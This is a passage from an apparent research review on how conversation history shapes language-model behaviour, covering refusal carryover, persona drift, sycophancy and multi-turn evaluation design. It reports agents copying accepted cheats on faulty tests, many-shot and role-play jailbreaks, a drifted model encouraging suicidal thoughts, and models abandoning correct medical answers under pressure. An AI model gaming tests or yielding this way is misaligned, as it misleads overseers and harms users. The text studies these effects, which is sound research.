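In teams whose members wrote the record as they worked, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some problems may invite cheating more than others, which would put more cheats in both the record and the replies. A later experiment avoids this by setting the number of accepted cheats in the record:

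| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

One example of an accepted cheat produced most of the effect here, whereas the 2024 jailbreak needed dozens or hundreds of examples. The cheat showed agents how to pass the faulty test, and its label suggested that passing it this way was allowed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions where it could see an accepted cheat.

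Vaid also changed the content while keeping the length almost constant. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A summary that mentions the cheat but omits the audit could therefore change the result considerably.

The apparent source of the cheat mattered less. All 84 agents copied a cheat attributed to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared in the record as their own earlier attempt. Nikeghbal and colleagues found the opposite tendency with arguments, which swayed models more when attributed to the models themselves. The researchers supplied the attribution in both studies, so neither result shows how models respond to earlier text they actually wrote.

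In another comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied cheats written by agents, but only 11 of 84 copied cheats written by the experimenters. The jailbreak shows that invented history can affect a model, but a tester's imitation of a real history may have a weaker effect than the original.

The experiment closest to a long conversation gave GPT-5.6 Luna agents two problems in a row in the same conversation. During the first problem, agents saw either a record containing an accepted cheat or an empty record. During the second, the record was empty for all of them. On the second problem, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others. Many of the agents that saw the cheat had probably cheated on the first problem too, so the difference could come from seeing a cheat, from their own earlier cheating, or from both.

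When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The gap between the groups fell from 38 points to 7, so removing the conversation removed most of the effect. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring an effect of history beyond what a summary explains, and it suggests that the effect is large. But the notes may have left out the cheat, and Vaid didn't test a group with the cheat added back to the notes.

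Keeping earlier history doesn't always change a model's behaviour much. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.6 Terra analysed a software flaw, showed that it was real and then tried to exploit it. On 50 tasks, keeping the context from earlier phases instead of starting each phase afresh lowered the rate of correct refusals by 3.9 percentage points and didn't change the rate of correct compliance. With one model and so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

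### Separating the ingredients

The three main studies separate some parts of the history better than others:

| | Anil and colleagues | Geng and colleagues | Vaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Varied, mostly together with the number of examples | Varied, but extra rounds and reading also added content | Number of cheats varied, not length alone |
| Content | Topic varied separately | Relevant sentences masked or extracted | Labels and single lines varied separately |
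| Order of earlier turns | Shuffled, but no comparison of orders | Not varied | Not varied |
| Model's own participation | None | Present in debates, but not isolated | Attribution varied; real participation not isolated |
| Summary of the same history | None | None; extracts are the nearest substitute | Handover notes, with no check for missing facts |

A tester can separate more of these with short conversations. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which every conversation ends with the same small request. That request comes either alone or after one of three others: a larger request on the same topic that the model is expected to refuse, a harmless question on that topic, or an unrelated request that it should also refuse. The harmless question tests whether any earlier exchange makes a difference, and the unrelated request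 tests whether any earlier refusal does. The model writes its own first reply each time. To learn whether that matters, the tester could show the same reply to a fresh session and attribute it to someone else.

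## Measurements of drift across whole conversations

Researchers can also let conversations run and record the model's behaviour at every turn. This can reveal changes they didn't anticipate, but they don't control the history before each turn. If a sensitive topic leads to a refusal at turn 5 and continues into turn 6, a second refusal is weak evidence that the first one influenced it.

### Does one refusal lead to another?

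*Old Habits Die Hard* measures carryover for three behaviours: refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear) and hallucination, which here means any wrong answer to a factual question. Each turn counts as having the behaviour or not. Let *a* be the probability of the behaviour after a turn that had it, and *b* the probability after a turn that didn't. These two numbers define a two-state Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one:

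| | Next turn has the behaviour | Next turn doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| After a turn with it | *a* | 1 − *a* |
| After a turn without it | *b* | 1 − *b* |

The trace of this table is the sum of the two diagonal entries, which are the probabilities of staying in the same state:

trace = *a* + (1 − *b*) = 1 + (*a* − *b*)

If the previous turn makes no difference, *a* equals *b* and the trace is 1. A trace of 1.6 means that the behaviour is 60 percentage points more likely after a turn that showed it than after one that didn't. In such a chain, a turn's influence is multiplied by *a* − *b* at every step, so when *a* − *b* is 0.6, about 8% of it is left after five turns.

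The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on six datasets, with 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and dataset. To keep each conversation on one subject, they started from a random question and repeatedly added the most similar question not yet used, then took stretches of consecutive questions. *Old Habits Die Hard* also reports traces for shuffled questions, and for one model (Llama) it compares replies to the same question after different previous turns. The last column below adds up the two probabilities from that comparison:

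| Behaviour and dataset | Similar questions together | Questions shuffled | Same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

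For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the traces for sycophancy and hallucination ranged from 0.99 to 1.40. The researchers left out refusal for these two models because the companies' filters may block requests before the model replies.

A model that ignores everything said earlier could produce the numbers in the first column, even though they look like strong carryover, especially for refusal. Suppose such a model refuses 90% of the questions in one long block about weapons and 10% of those in an equally long block about diets. If it refused the last question, the conversation is probably in the weapons block, so it will probably refuse the next one too. The probability of two refusals in a row is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, and the probability of one refusal is 0.5, so *a* = 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. By symmetry 1 − *b* is also 0.82, and the trace is 1.64.

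More generally, if neighbouring questions have the same refusal probability *p* and the model has no memory,

trace − 1 = variance of *p* / [*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)]

where *p̄* is the average of *p*. The trace then measures how much the topics differ.

*Old Habits Die Hard* also finds that behaviour two and three turns back helps to predict the next turn, though less than the last turn does. The model with no memory also produces this pattern. In the weapons and diets example, changing an earlier turn from an answer to a refusal, when every turn since was a refusal, raises the predicted chance that the next turn is a refusal. The increase is 64 percentage points if the changed turn is one turn back, 39 if it is two back and 8 if it is three back. Earlier refusals help the prediction because each one adds evidence about which block the conversation is in.

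The paper doesn't report a history-free baseline, which would separate the two explanations. To build one, the tester would ask each question in a fresh session, put the answers in the original order and compute the trace. Anything above that baseline in the real conversations would be due to history.

Shuffling the questions brought the average trace down to 1.06. The researchers conclude that carryover depends on a coherent topic. They may be right, but shuffling also breaks up the topic blocks, so even a memoryless model's trace would fall to 1. Topic blocks can't explain the small excess over 1 that remains after shuffling. With nearly 2,000 transitions per model and dataset, chance would typically move a trace by about 0.02, so the trace of 1.12 for one kind of sycophancy is probably a real effect of conversation history.

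The comparison that holds the question fixed comes closest to a causal test. It gives 1.17 and 1.05 for refusal, far below 1.57 and 1.59, although those higher figures were averages over three models. But the earlier turns still differ in more than whether the model refused. A question that usually follows other dangerous questions will more often come after a refusal, and the model may be reacting to those questions rather than to its own reply. The evidence so far fits a modest carryover effect, with topic accounting for much of the higher figures.

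The paper's title refers to a "geometric trap". The researchers averaged the models' internal activations (the numbers a layer computes for each token) over turns with the behaviour and over turns without it, then measured the angle between the two averages. Across models and datasets, the angle correlated with the size of the trace (rank correlation 0.78). The angles were 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. But when the researchers shuffled the questions, the traces fell while the angles stayed about the same. The angle therefore seems to measure how different refusing and answering are inside the model, which may have nothing to do with earlier turns holding the behaviour in place.

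### The same problem in users' behaviour

A much larger dataset on users shows how big this confound can be. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections. They recorded whether users questioned an answer, by asking for evidence or disputing it. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one.

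When Biswas and Lin compared turns only within the same conversation, by subtracting each conversation's average, the estimate fell from 25.5 points to −2.9. This method biases the result downwards when conversations have few turns, so they also looked at longer ones. The estimate was +2.7 points for conversations with at least eight usable exchanges and +3.9 for those with at least ten. A correction for the bias gave +7.6, though it relies on splitting conversations that are already short.

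They also shuffled the turns within each conversation. Users disputed an answer 24.6 points more often after a dispute than after accepting an answer, and the shuffled conversations still showed a gap of 18.3 points. Most of the repetition therefore comes from some conversations having more disputes than others, and only 6.3 points depend on the order.

The same shuffle would be easy to run on records of a model's refusals, but it can remove lasting effects of early history along with the confound. If a bad exchange at turn 1 makes a user suspicious for the next 30 turns, the whole conversation has a high average, and this method treats that average as a fixed feature of the conversation rather than an effect of turn 1.

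### Drift away from the assistant's usual character

A simple label such as "refused" may miss gradual changes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such changes in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. They subtracted the mean of these role averages from the average for the model's ordinary replies to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default character.

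Other AI models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three tested models stayed near their default when the subject was coding or writing. All three moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

To find the cause, Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used them to predict the position of the model's next reply. The latest message predicted the position well, with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) of 0.53 to 0.77, but barely predicted the change from the previous reply (*R*² = 0.10). They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the position of the previous reply, though they note that the message itself depends on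 the conversation.

The latest message can act as a small summary of the history, so a regression on it will attribute to that message effects that began earlier. One of the paper's examples of a message that causes drift begins "You're still hedging", which nobody would write in a first message. It shows that the model has hedged before and that the user has already objected. The latest message also reveals the subject of the conversation. Therapy conversations have lower positions than coding conversations, so a program that only recognised the subject would predict positions fairly well.

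The low figure for change doesn't help decide the matter, because a model that responds only to the latest message would give a similar one. Suppose that the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position and the rest is noise, and that the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5, since users tend to stay on a subject. The latest message would then explain only about 12% of the variation in the change, because the change also depends on the previous message and on the noise in both replies. A model that drifted slowly through a steadily emotional conversation could also give a low figure.

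To separate the effect of the earlier conversation from that of the last message, a tester has to send the same last message after different histories. Lu and colleagues did this in a two-turn experiment. They combined 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 first turns, and followed each with the same 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the default assistant, the more often the model complied with the harmful requests, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

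The role prompt can explain this result, although the last message can't. The prompt was still in the context at the second turn, and it may have both shifted the first reply and contributed to the second. The roles *angel* and *demon* were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon role produced more harmful replies. A one-line summary such as "the model is playing a demon" would probably reproduce much of that difference.

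Lu and colleagues also changed the activations directly, keeping the model's position on the axis from falling below a set value. This cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability, so the position on the axis affects behaviour. In one long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Limiting the activations reduced the harm. These results don't show whether a summary of the conversation would have moved the model just as far.

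*ContextEcho* (2026) probes for similar changes of character at 12 points along a coding session of 9,643 agent steps. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Even a short session can therefore show drift, and comparing only the first and last probes would miss when it began. Compaction, which replaces older history with a summary, didn't reliably reset the drift.

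### Does drift level off?

If small errors build on one another, a model should move further from its instructions the longer a conversation lasts. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a stable level. They gave a tested model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation and compared the probabilities each gave to the possible next tokens. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

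*D* = Σ *q*(*y*) log[*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)]

Here *q*(*y*) is the tested model's probability for output *y* and *p*(*y*) is the reference model's. *D* is zero if the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as the tested model gives more probability to outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. *D* can't detect drift that both models share.

They describe the change from turn to turn with a recurrence:

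*D*ₙₑₓₜ = *D* + *g*(*D*) + *η* − *δ*

The function *g* is the systematic pull up or down at the current level of drift, *η* is random noise, and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. Drift is at equilibrium when its expected change is zero. If *g* is negative above that level and positive below it, drift returns to equilibrium after a disturbance.

In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while the user asked for things that conflicted with them. Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results, change = *a* + *bD*, and estimated the equilibrium as −*a*/*b*. They take a negative slope *b* as evidence of a restoring force:

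| Model | Reminders | Slope *b* | *R*² | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 0.28 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 0.54 | 17.6 |

However, a negative slope can arise from noise alone. If the divergence at each turn is a fixed average plus an independent random error, an unusually high value will usually be followed by a lower one, because the next error is unlikely to be as large. The current error is added to the current level and subtracted from the change to the next turn, so the expected slope is −1. The expected *R*² is 0.5, and −*a*/*b* is the average. The results for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B without reminders match these values almost perfectly.

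In the spring described earlier, each turn keeps a fraction of the previous turn's tendency. A spring that keeps half would have a slope of −0.5, and an integrator, which keeps everything, would have a slope of 0. A slope of −1 means that nothing carries over from one turn's divergence to the next. The result is therefore some evidence against steady accumulation, at least over eight turns, but it isn't evidence of a force that pulls the model back. Measurement noise also pushes the slope towards −1, so it could hide slow drift.

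The slope of −2.44 implies an unstable equilibrium under the paper's own equation. A divergence 1 point above the equilibrium would on average be followed by one 1.44 points below it, then one about 2 points above, and the swings would keep growing. It is more likely that the slope is unreliable, because eight turns provide only seven changes from which to estimate it.

Reminders of the original goal had mixed effects on these estimates and raised the equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B. They helped more clearly in the second task, which used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with the tested models playing the customers. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% for the three models tested, and another model's ratings of how well they stuck to their role and goal rose by 16% to 27%. The goal was already in the context, so repeating it near the end seems to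 help even though it adds no new facts. If that holds for safety rules, a summary that restates a rule could make a model behave better than it would with the full history, and a test based on the summary would then be too optimistic.

### Where conversations between models end up

An attractor is a state or set of states that a system approaches from many starting points. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. They cite an earlier case in which over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

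The researchers first had each model debate a copy of itself. All debates on a topic opened with the same neutral statement, but the embeddings of the replies moved apart, and each model's debates tended to end in its own region of the embedding space. The same pattern appeared when the models had no side to argue and when the researchers repeated some debates with new random seeds, which suggests that it comes from the models rather than from their roles or chance.

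Ko and Geiping's measure of how separate the regions are is less convincing, because they treat any score above 1 as separation, yet two models with identical sets of final replies would score 2. The score is the average squared distance between two models' final replies, divided by the spread of one model's own final replies. That distance already includes the spread of both models' replies, so no data could give a score below 1. The actual scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, with half of the eight models below 2.

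When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated itself. The influence was often one-sided. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way towards its partners' usual end points, while Claude Haiku moved only 27%. Models paired with Claude Haiku also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does.

In these experiments, a model's end point may depend only on its partner's last message. A model that copies the tone of whatever it has just read would move towards its partner even if the preceding 18 turns had no effect. Ko and Geiping found that models have typical end points, but this does little to explain why models stay there. Showing that an end point attracts conversations would require pushing a conversation away from it and seeing whether it comes back. The debaters also did not always come to agree.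 Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive stance throughout, while its replies became more like its partners' in other ways.

### Sudden and gradual change

Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long patients live after a treatment. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) used it to measure how long nine models kept answering correctly when challenged. They took questions that a model had first answered correctly, challenged the answer up to eight times and recorded the first turn at which the model gave a wrong one.

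The hazard *h*(*t*) is the probability of a first failure at turn *t*, given no failure before it. The probability of lasting beyond turn *t* is

*S*(*t*) = [1 − *h*(1)] × [1 − *h*(2)] × … × [1 − *h*(*t*)]

With a hazard of 10% at every turn, 43% of conversations would survive all eight challenges. This method can use conversations in which the model never fails, and it distinguishes a model that gives in at once from one that gives in at turn 7. But it stops at the first failure, so it can't show whether the model later returns to the right answer.

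Li and colleagues compared two kinds of change in the user's messages. Abrupt change is the distance between the embeddings of consecutive messages, and cumulative change is the sum of those distances so far. Larger abrupt changes were associated with a higher risk of failure, with hazard ratios from about 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 to 4.6 for GPT-4o. A ratio of 2 means the risk doubles for each unit of change. Larger cumulative change was associated with a lower risk, with ratios of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to gradual change.

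All the challenges came from eight templates, including "Are you sure?" and a message that suggests a particular wrong answer, so the distance between two messages depends mainly on which template follows which. In an ordinary conversation, a large distance might instead reflect a change of topic, such as from cooking to chemistry. With these templates, the risk might rise because the new message is more persuasive rather than because it differs from the one before.

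The protective effect of cumulative change could come from selection. Suppose a model never gives in on half of the questions, and has a 50% chance of giving in at each large change on the other, vulnerable half. It then gives in at the first large change in 25% of conversations. Among the conversations where it hasn't given in after three such changes, only one in nine involves a vulnerable question, so the risk at the next change is below 6%. The average risk has fallen by more than three quarters, although the model hasn't adapted to anything.

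The paper also links greater cumulative change to earlier failure. Li and colleagues sorted conversations by risk and describe the high-risk group as the quarter with the most cumulative change. Its median survival was 4.2 turns, against more than 7.8 for the low-risk group. This is hard to reconcile with the first analysis, in which cumulative change was protective, unless the other variables in that analysis account for the reversal.

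Their best models for predicting failure ranked conversations correctly 87% of the time, but these models use summaries of each whole conversation. If a summary covers only the turns before a failure, longer-lasting conversations will show more cumulative change simply because they include more turns, so the models are partly given the outcome they are meant to predict. A simpler test of whether earlier challenges weaken an AI model would be to compare failure rates on the sixth challenge when it follows the other five and when it comes straight after the original answer.

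### Two explanations that fit the same transcripts

In these studies, behaviour changes during conversations, and the most recent text predicts it best. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, the last turn matters more than earlier turns. Lu and colleagues can predict a model's position from the latest message, and Li and colleagues find that abrupt changes are the most dangerous. Dongre and colleagues find no steady build-up over their short conversations. Drift also depends heavily on the subject of the conversation, so a test that covers only coding could miss drift that is common in conversations about personal problems.

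Only *ContextEcho* examines behaviour after compaction. The other studies never replace the history with a summary, so they can't measure any effect of the history beyond what a summary explains. It is also hard to tell from them whether the history has any effect at all, and more data of the same kind may not help. Pure carryover can be modelled with an urn that starts with one red ball for "refuse" and one white ball for "answer". At each turn, you draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour, so every refusal makes the next one more likely.

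A model with no memory might refuse at a constant rate within each conversation but at different rates across conversations, perhaps because their topics differ. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the probability of three refusals in the first three turns is 1/4. It is also 1/4 for the urn (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4). The two processes give the same probability to every possible sequence of refusals and answers, so you couldn't tell them apart even with a million transcripts scored this way.

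An experiment could distinguish the urn model from the model with no memory. If a tester changes one earlier refusal into an answer and keeps the topic the same, the chance of a refusal at the next turn falls in the urn model but stays the same in the model with no memory.

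## Experiments that replay the same conversation in a different form

In a replay experiment, the tester gives the model the content of a conversation in another form, or with some turns edited, and compares the results. Testers need a replay to change one earlier turn and keep the rest. Most replay experiments use tasks with known right answers, such as maths problems and database queries, because a program can score them. They measure how well a model performs the task, not how safely it behaves, but a safety test would need the same controls.

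### One problem in three forms

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether models do worse when the user reveals a task bit by bit. In one of their maths problems, a boy called Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long does he need to get to 60? Eight snowballs melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The models received such problems in three forms:

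- **Full:** the original problem in one message.
- **Concatenated:** the same facts as a list of short statements, also in one message.
- **Gradual:** a first message that asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. A simulated user, played by another model, then adds at most one fact per turn, and the tested model replies each time.

In the gradual form, the model may answer "three hours" after the user gives the rate of 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60. When the user then mentions the melting, the model has to abandon an answer that is already in its context.

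The study covered 15 models and 600 tasks of six kinds, with ten runs of each task in each form. These are the average scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100:

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
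| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores on the concatenated form were 95% as high as on the full form, and scores on the gradual form were 61% as high. The gradual scores were lower even though the scoring method favours that form. A gradual conversation ends as soon as the model answers correctly, so the model may get several attempts, compared with one in the other two forms.

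Newer models do better but still lose points in the gradual form. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison of full and gradual forms with five models. The gap ranged from 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Qwen3-14B.

The concatenated form controls for lost information. If the researchers had dropped or garbled a fact when they split up a problem, the model would fail on the concatenated form too. But the 95% figure is partly a result of selection, because they discarded any task whose concatenated version scored below 80% of the full version in trial runs. For the tasks they kept, missing facts can't explain the much larger drop in the gradual form.

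The gradual form still differs from the concatenated form because the facts arrive in separate turns, the model replies before it has all of them, and its replies stay in the context. The concatenated message contains no model replies, so it also differs from a transcript pasted into one message.

Laban and Hayashi added a condition to four of the six kinds of task. At the end of a gradual conversation, the user restated everything in a single message and the model got one more attempt. GPT-4o scored 76.6, against 90.9 when it received the concatenated list in a fresh session. For GPT-4o-mini the scores were 66.5 and 84.4. The last message contained all the facts in both cases, with only small differences in wording, so the earlier conversation lowered the scores by 14 to 18 points. This is close to a residual history effect, measured on task scores.

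Having several turns doesn't cause this by itself. The same two models scored about as well when they translated a document two sentences at a time as when they received all ten sentences at once. A model can translate each part without knowing what comes next, but in the snowball problem the last fact changes the whole answer.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the drop comes from a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than from a lack of ability to do the tasks. Training can shrink the drop. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) rewarded models for holding back an answer when they lacked information, and their performance on this benchmark rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. A tester therefore can't assume that a history effect found in one model will exist in its successor.

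### Ability or reliability

Laban and Hayashi split the drop into two parts. For each task, they define a model's *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of its scores over ten runs, which is roughly its best performance. They define *unreliability* as the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average from the full form to the gradual form, and unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that the models mostly become less reliable and lose only a little ability.

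When tasks are scored as right or wrong, these measures exaggerate the contrast between the changes in aptitude and reliability. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs in the full form and in seven of ten in the gradual form. Its 90th percentile is 100 both times, so its aptitude is unchanged, but its 10th percentile falls from 100 to 0, so its unreliability rises from the minimum to the maximum. A moderate fall in the chance of success therefore appears entirely as lost reliability.

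The split shows that models can still solve most of these problems some of the time. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make them much more reliable. With both the model and the simulated user at zero, unreliability was still about 30 points in gradual conversations, compared with 3 to 7 points in the full form. Rounding differences remain at temperature zero, and they have more turns to grow in a gradual conversation.

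Conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Answering early may well lower the score, because the model then relies on a wrong draft. But the researchers didn't control when a model answered, and some problems may be both harder and more likely to prompt early answers.

### Medical suggestions, one at a time

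A chatbot could harm a patient if it drops a correct diagnosis because the user suggests another one. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by turning multiple-choice medical questions into conversations. The model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong one. In each later turn, the user offers another wrong option and asks whether the model would like to keep its answer or switch. The model passes only if it never switches.

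In a second version, the researchers removed the correct answer and made "None of the above" the right choice. They then checked how often a model that had chosen it would adopt a wrong suggestion, and how often it would adopt the correct answer if the user suggested that. The table gives percentages for questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam:

| Model | Correct, all options at once | Correct throughout, one option at a time | Adopts a wrong suggestion | Adopts the correct suggestion |
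|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 4.2 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 80.0 | 15.4 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 56.3 | 38.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2 | 5.9 | 49.2 | 47.7 |
| Average of 17 models | 57.4 | 41.0 | 36.3 | 65.7 |

Guo and colleagues call the drop between the first two columns a "conversation tax". Part of this drop may come from the scoring. A model with no memory that picks the correct answer in 93% of two-way choices would get three in a row right only 80% of the time (0.93³). If the same model scores 85% when it sees all the options together, its score would drop by five points even though nothing carries over between turns. To measure the effect of the conversation, the researchers would have to ask each two-way question in a fresh session and multiply the results.

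The Qwen 3 results seem to reflect a different problem. The 8B, 14B and 32B versions all scored about 6% on this set of questions and about 13% on the other two sets, which is close to the chance of correctly guessing four coin tosses in a row (6%) and three in a row (12.5%). These models also adopted right and wrong suggestions about equally often, as they would if they were guessing. Perhaps they couldn't handle the format of the follow-up question. Without these three models, the average drop in the table shrinks from 16.4 points to 7.5.

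The paper's most worrying claim is that models are even worse at defending "None of the above", with an average drop of 32.4 points. But each model's single-message baseline for this claim is identical to its baseline for choosing the correct answer, so the comparison is between two different tasks. The paper also reports that several models, including Llama 3 70B, chose "None of the above" at close to chance rates even when they saw all the options at once. For those models, the true drop must be much smaller than the one in the table of results.

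The switching rates don't depend on that baseline, so they are still informative. GPT-5.2 could usually tell a good suggestion from a bad one, though on harder cases from medical journals it accepted 20% of the bad ones, while GPT-4o accepted 53%. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) spreads the facts of a clinical case over several turns and checks that no information gets lost. This format is closer to how patients talk, and it has the control for missing facts that makes the snowball experiment convincing.

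### Shortening the model's side of the conversation

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* starts from real conversations instead of exam questions. The researchers took 350 of them, each with five to ten exchanges, from two public collections. At each turn after the first, they had four models reply to the user's message in five contexts. One was the full history, and the other four appear in the table. GPT-5 then compared each reply with the full-history reply for quality and for staying on topic. The last two columns give the number of models, out of four, that did about as well as with the full history:

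| Context | What the model sees of the past | On topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised | All user messages; each model reply cut to one sentence | 4 | 3 |
| Last exchange | Only the most recent message and reply | 4 | 3 |
| Replies omitted | All user messages; a placeholder for each reply | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing | Only the current message | 0 | 0 |

"About as well" is a generous standard, since it includes cases where the full history worked clearly but only slightly better. Even so, one-sentence summaries often worked as well as the full replies or better. They also made the new replies about 25% shorter, because the models repeated themselves less. So little history is enough partly because 36.4% of the later user messages were new requests that made sense alone.

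The summarised context keeps every user message word for word, so it removes much less than compacting a whole agent history does. If a user had pressed the model twenty times, all twenty messages would remain. The result suggests that response quality often doesn't depend on the exact wording of the model's earlier messages, but it provides little evidence about the user's messages.

The replies in these histories also came from other models, mostly older ones. In another experiment, the researchers gave each model its own earlier replies. Two of the four models, GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model, did better with the replies omitted than with the full history.

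GPT-5 judged only quality and relevance, not whether a model gave dangerous advice, leaked private data or broke a rule it had accepted earlier. A one-sentence summary can contain enough for a helpful answer but leave out an earlier refusal that a safe answer depends on.

### Errors that carry over

The same paper examines why keeping the full history sometimes makes replies worse. In one example, a user asks GPT-5.2 for code to plot data with a method called UMAP, and two turns later writes "Use TSNE instead". The model writes the new function but copies a setting from the old one that doesn't work with the new method. When its earlier replies are removed, it writes correct code. The researchers call it *context pollution* when an error, invention or habit from an earlier reply spoils a later one.

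Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged pollution in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 turns (14.3%), in 59 of 150 conversations (39.3%). In the most common type, GPT-5.2 continued with its earlier approach after the user had asked for something else. This type matters most for safety because an agent that kept following its old plan after a user said "stop" would be doing the same thing.

The researchers tested whether the pollution came from the content of the earlier replies or just from the amount of text. For the 96 turns with the three most common types of pollution, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated passages of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no pollution in any of the new answers.

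The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because pollution means carrying over a fault from an earlier reply, and random Wikipedia passages contain no such fault. The researchers also don't report generating the 96 replies again with the original history. Some would probably have been fine the second time, and the judge may have flagged some by mistake. Individual cases like the plotting code are still persuasive, since a reader can see what the model copied.

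### Editing only what the model said

Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that measured the time to a first wrong answer) ran edited replays of thousands of recorded conversations. They started with gradual conversations like the one about snowballs, kept all the user's messages, replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final reply again. Any systematic change in the score should come from what the model had said earlier.

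Across 2,973 conversations, erasing the model's own words raised the average score from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gain of .027 (95% confidence interval .013 to .041) is small but probably real. The average gap between the full and gradual forms in these models was about .19, so the gain closed about a seventh of it.

The average also combines effects in opposite directions. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by .149, so the other four models gained about .07 on average. Scores rose by .223 on tasks that call software functions and fell by .133 on coding tasks. A plausible reason is that a draft program contains work the model can reuse, whereas a premature function call mostly contains guesses. Erasing the replies removes both their mistakes and their useful content, and the change in score shows only the net effect.

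"Acknowledged" is also much shorter than a normal reply, so the gain might have come from a shorter context. In 264 of the conversations, Li and colleagues repeated the word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was .068 with the long filler and .069 with the short one. Length therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain, although a word repeated hundreds of times isn't normal text, and replies with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens.

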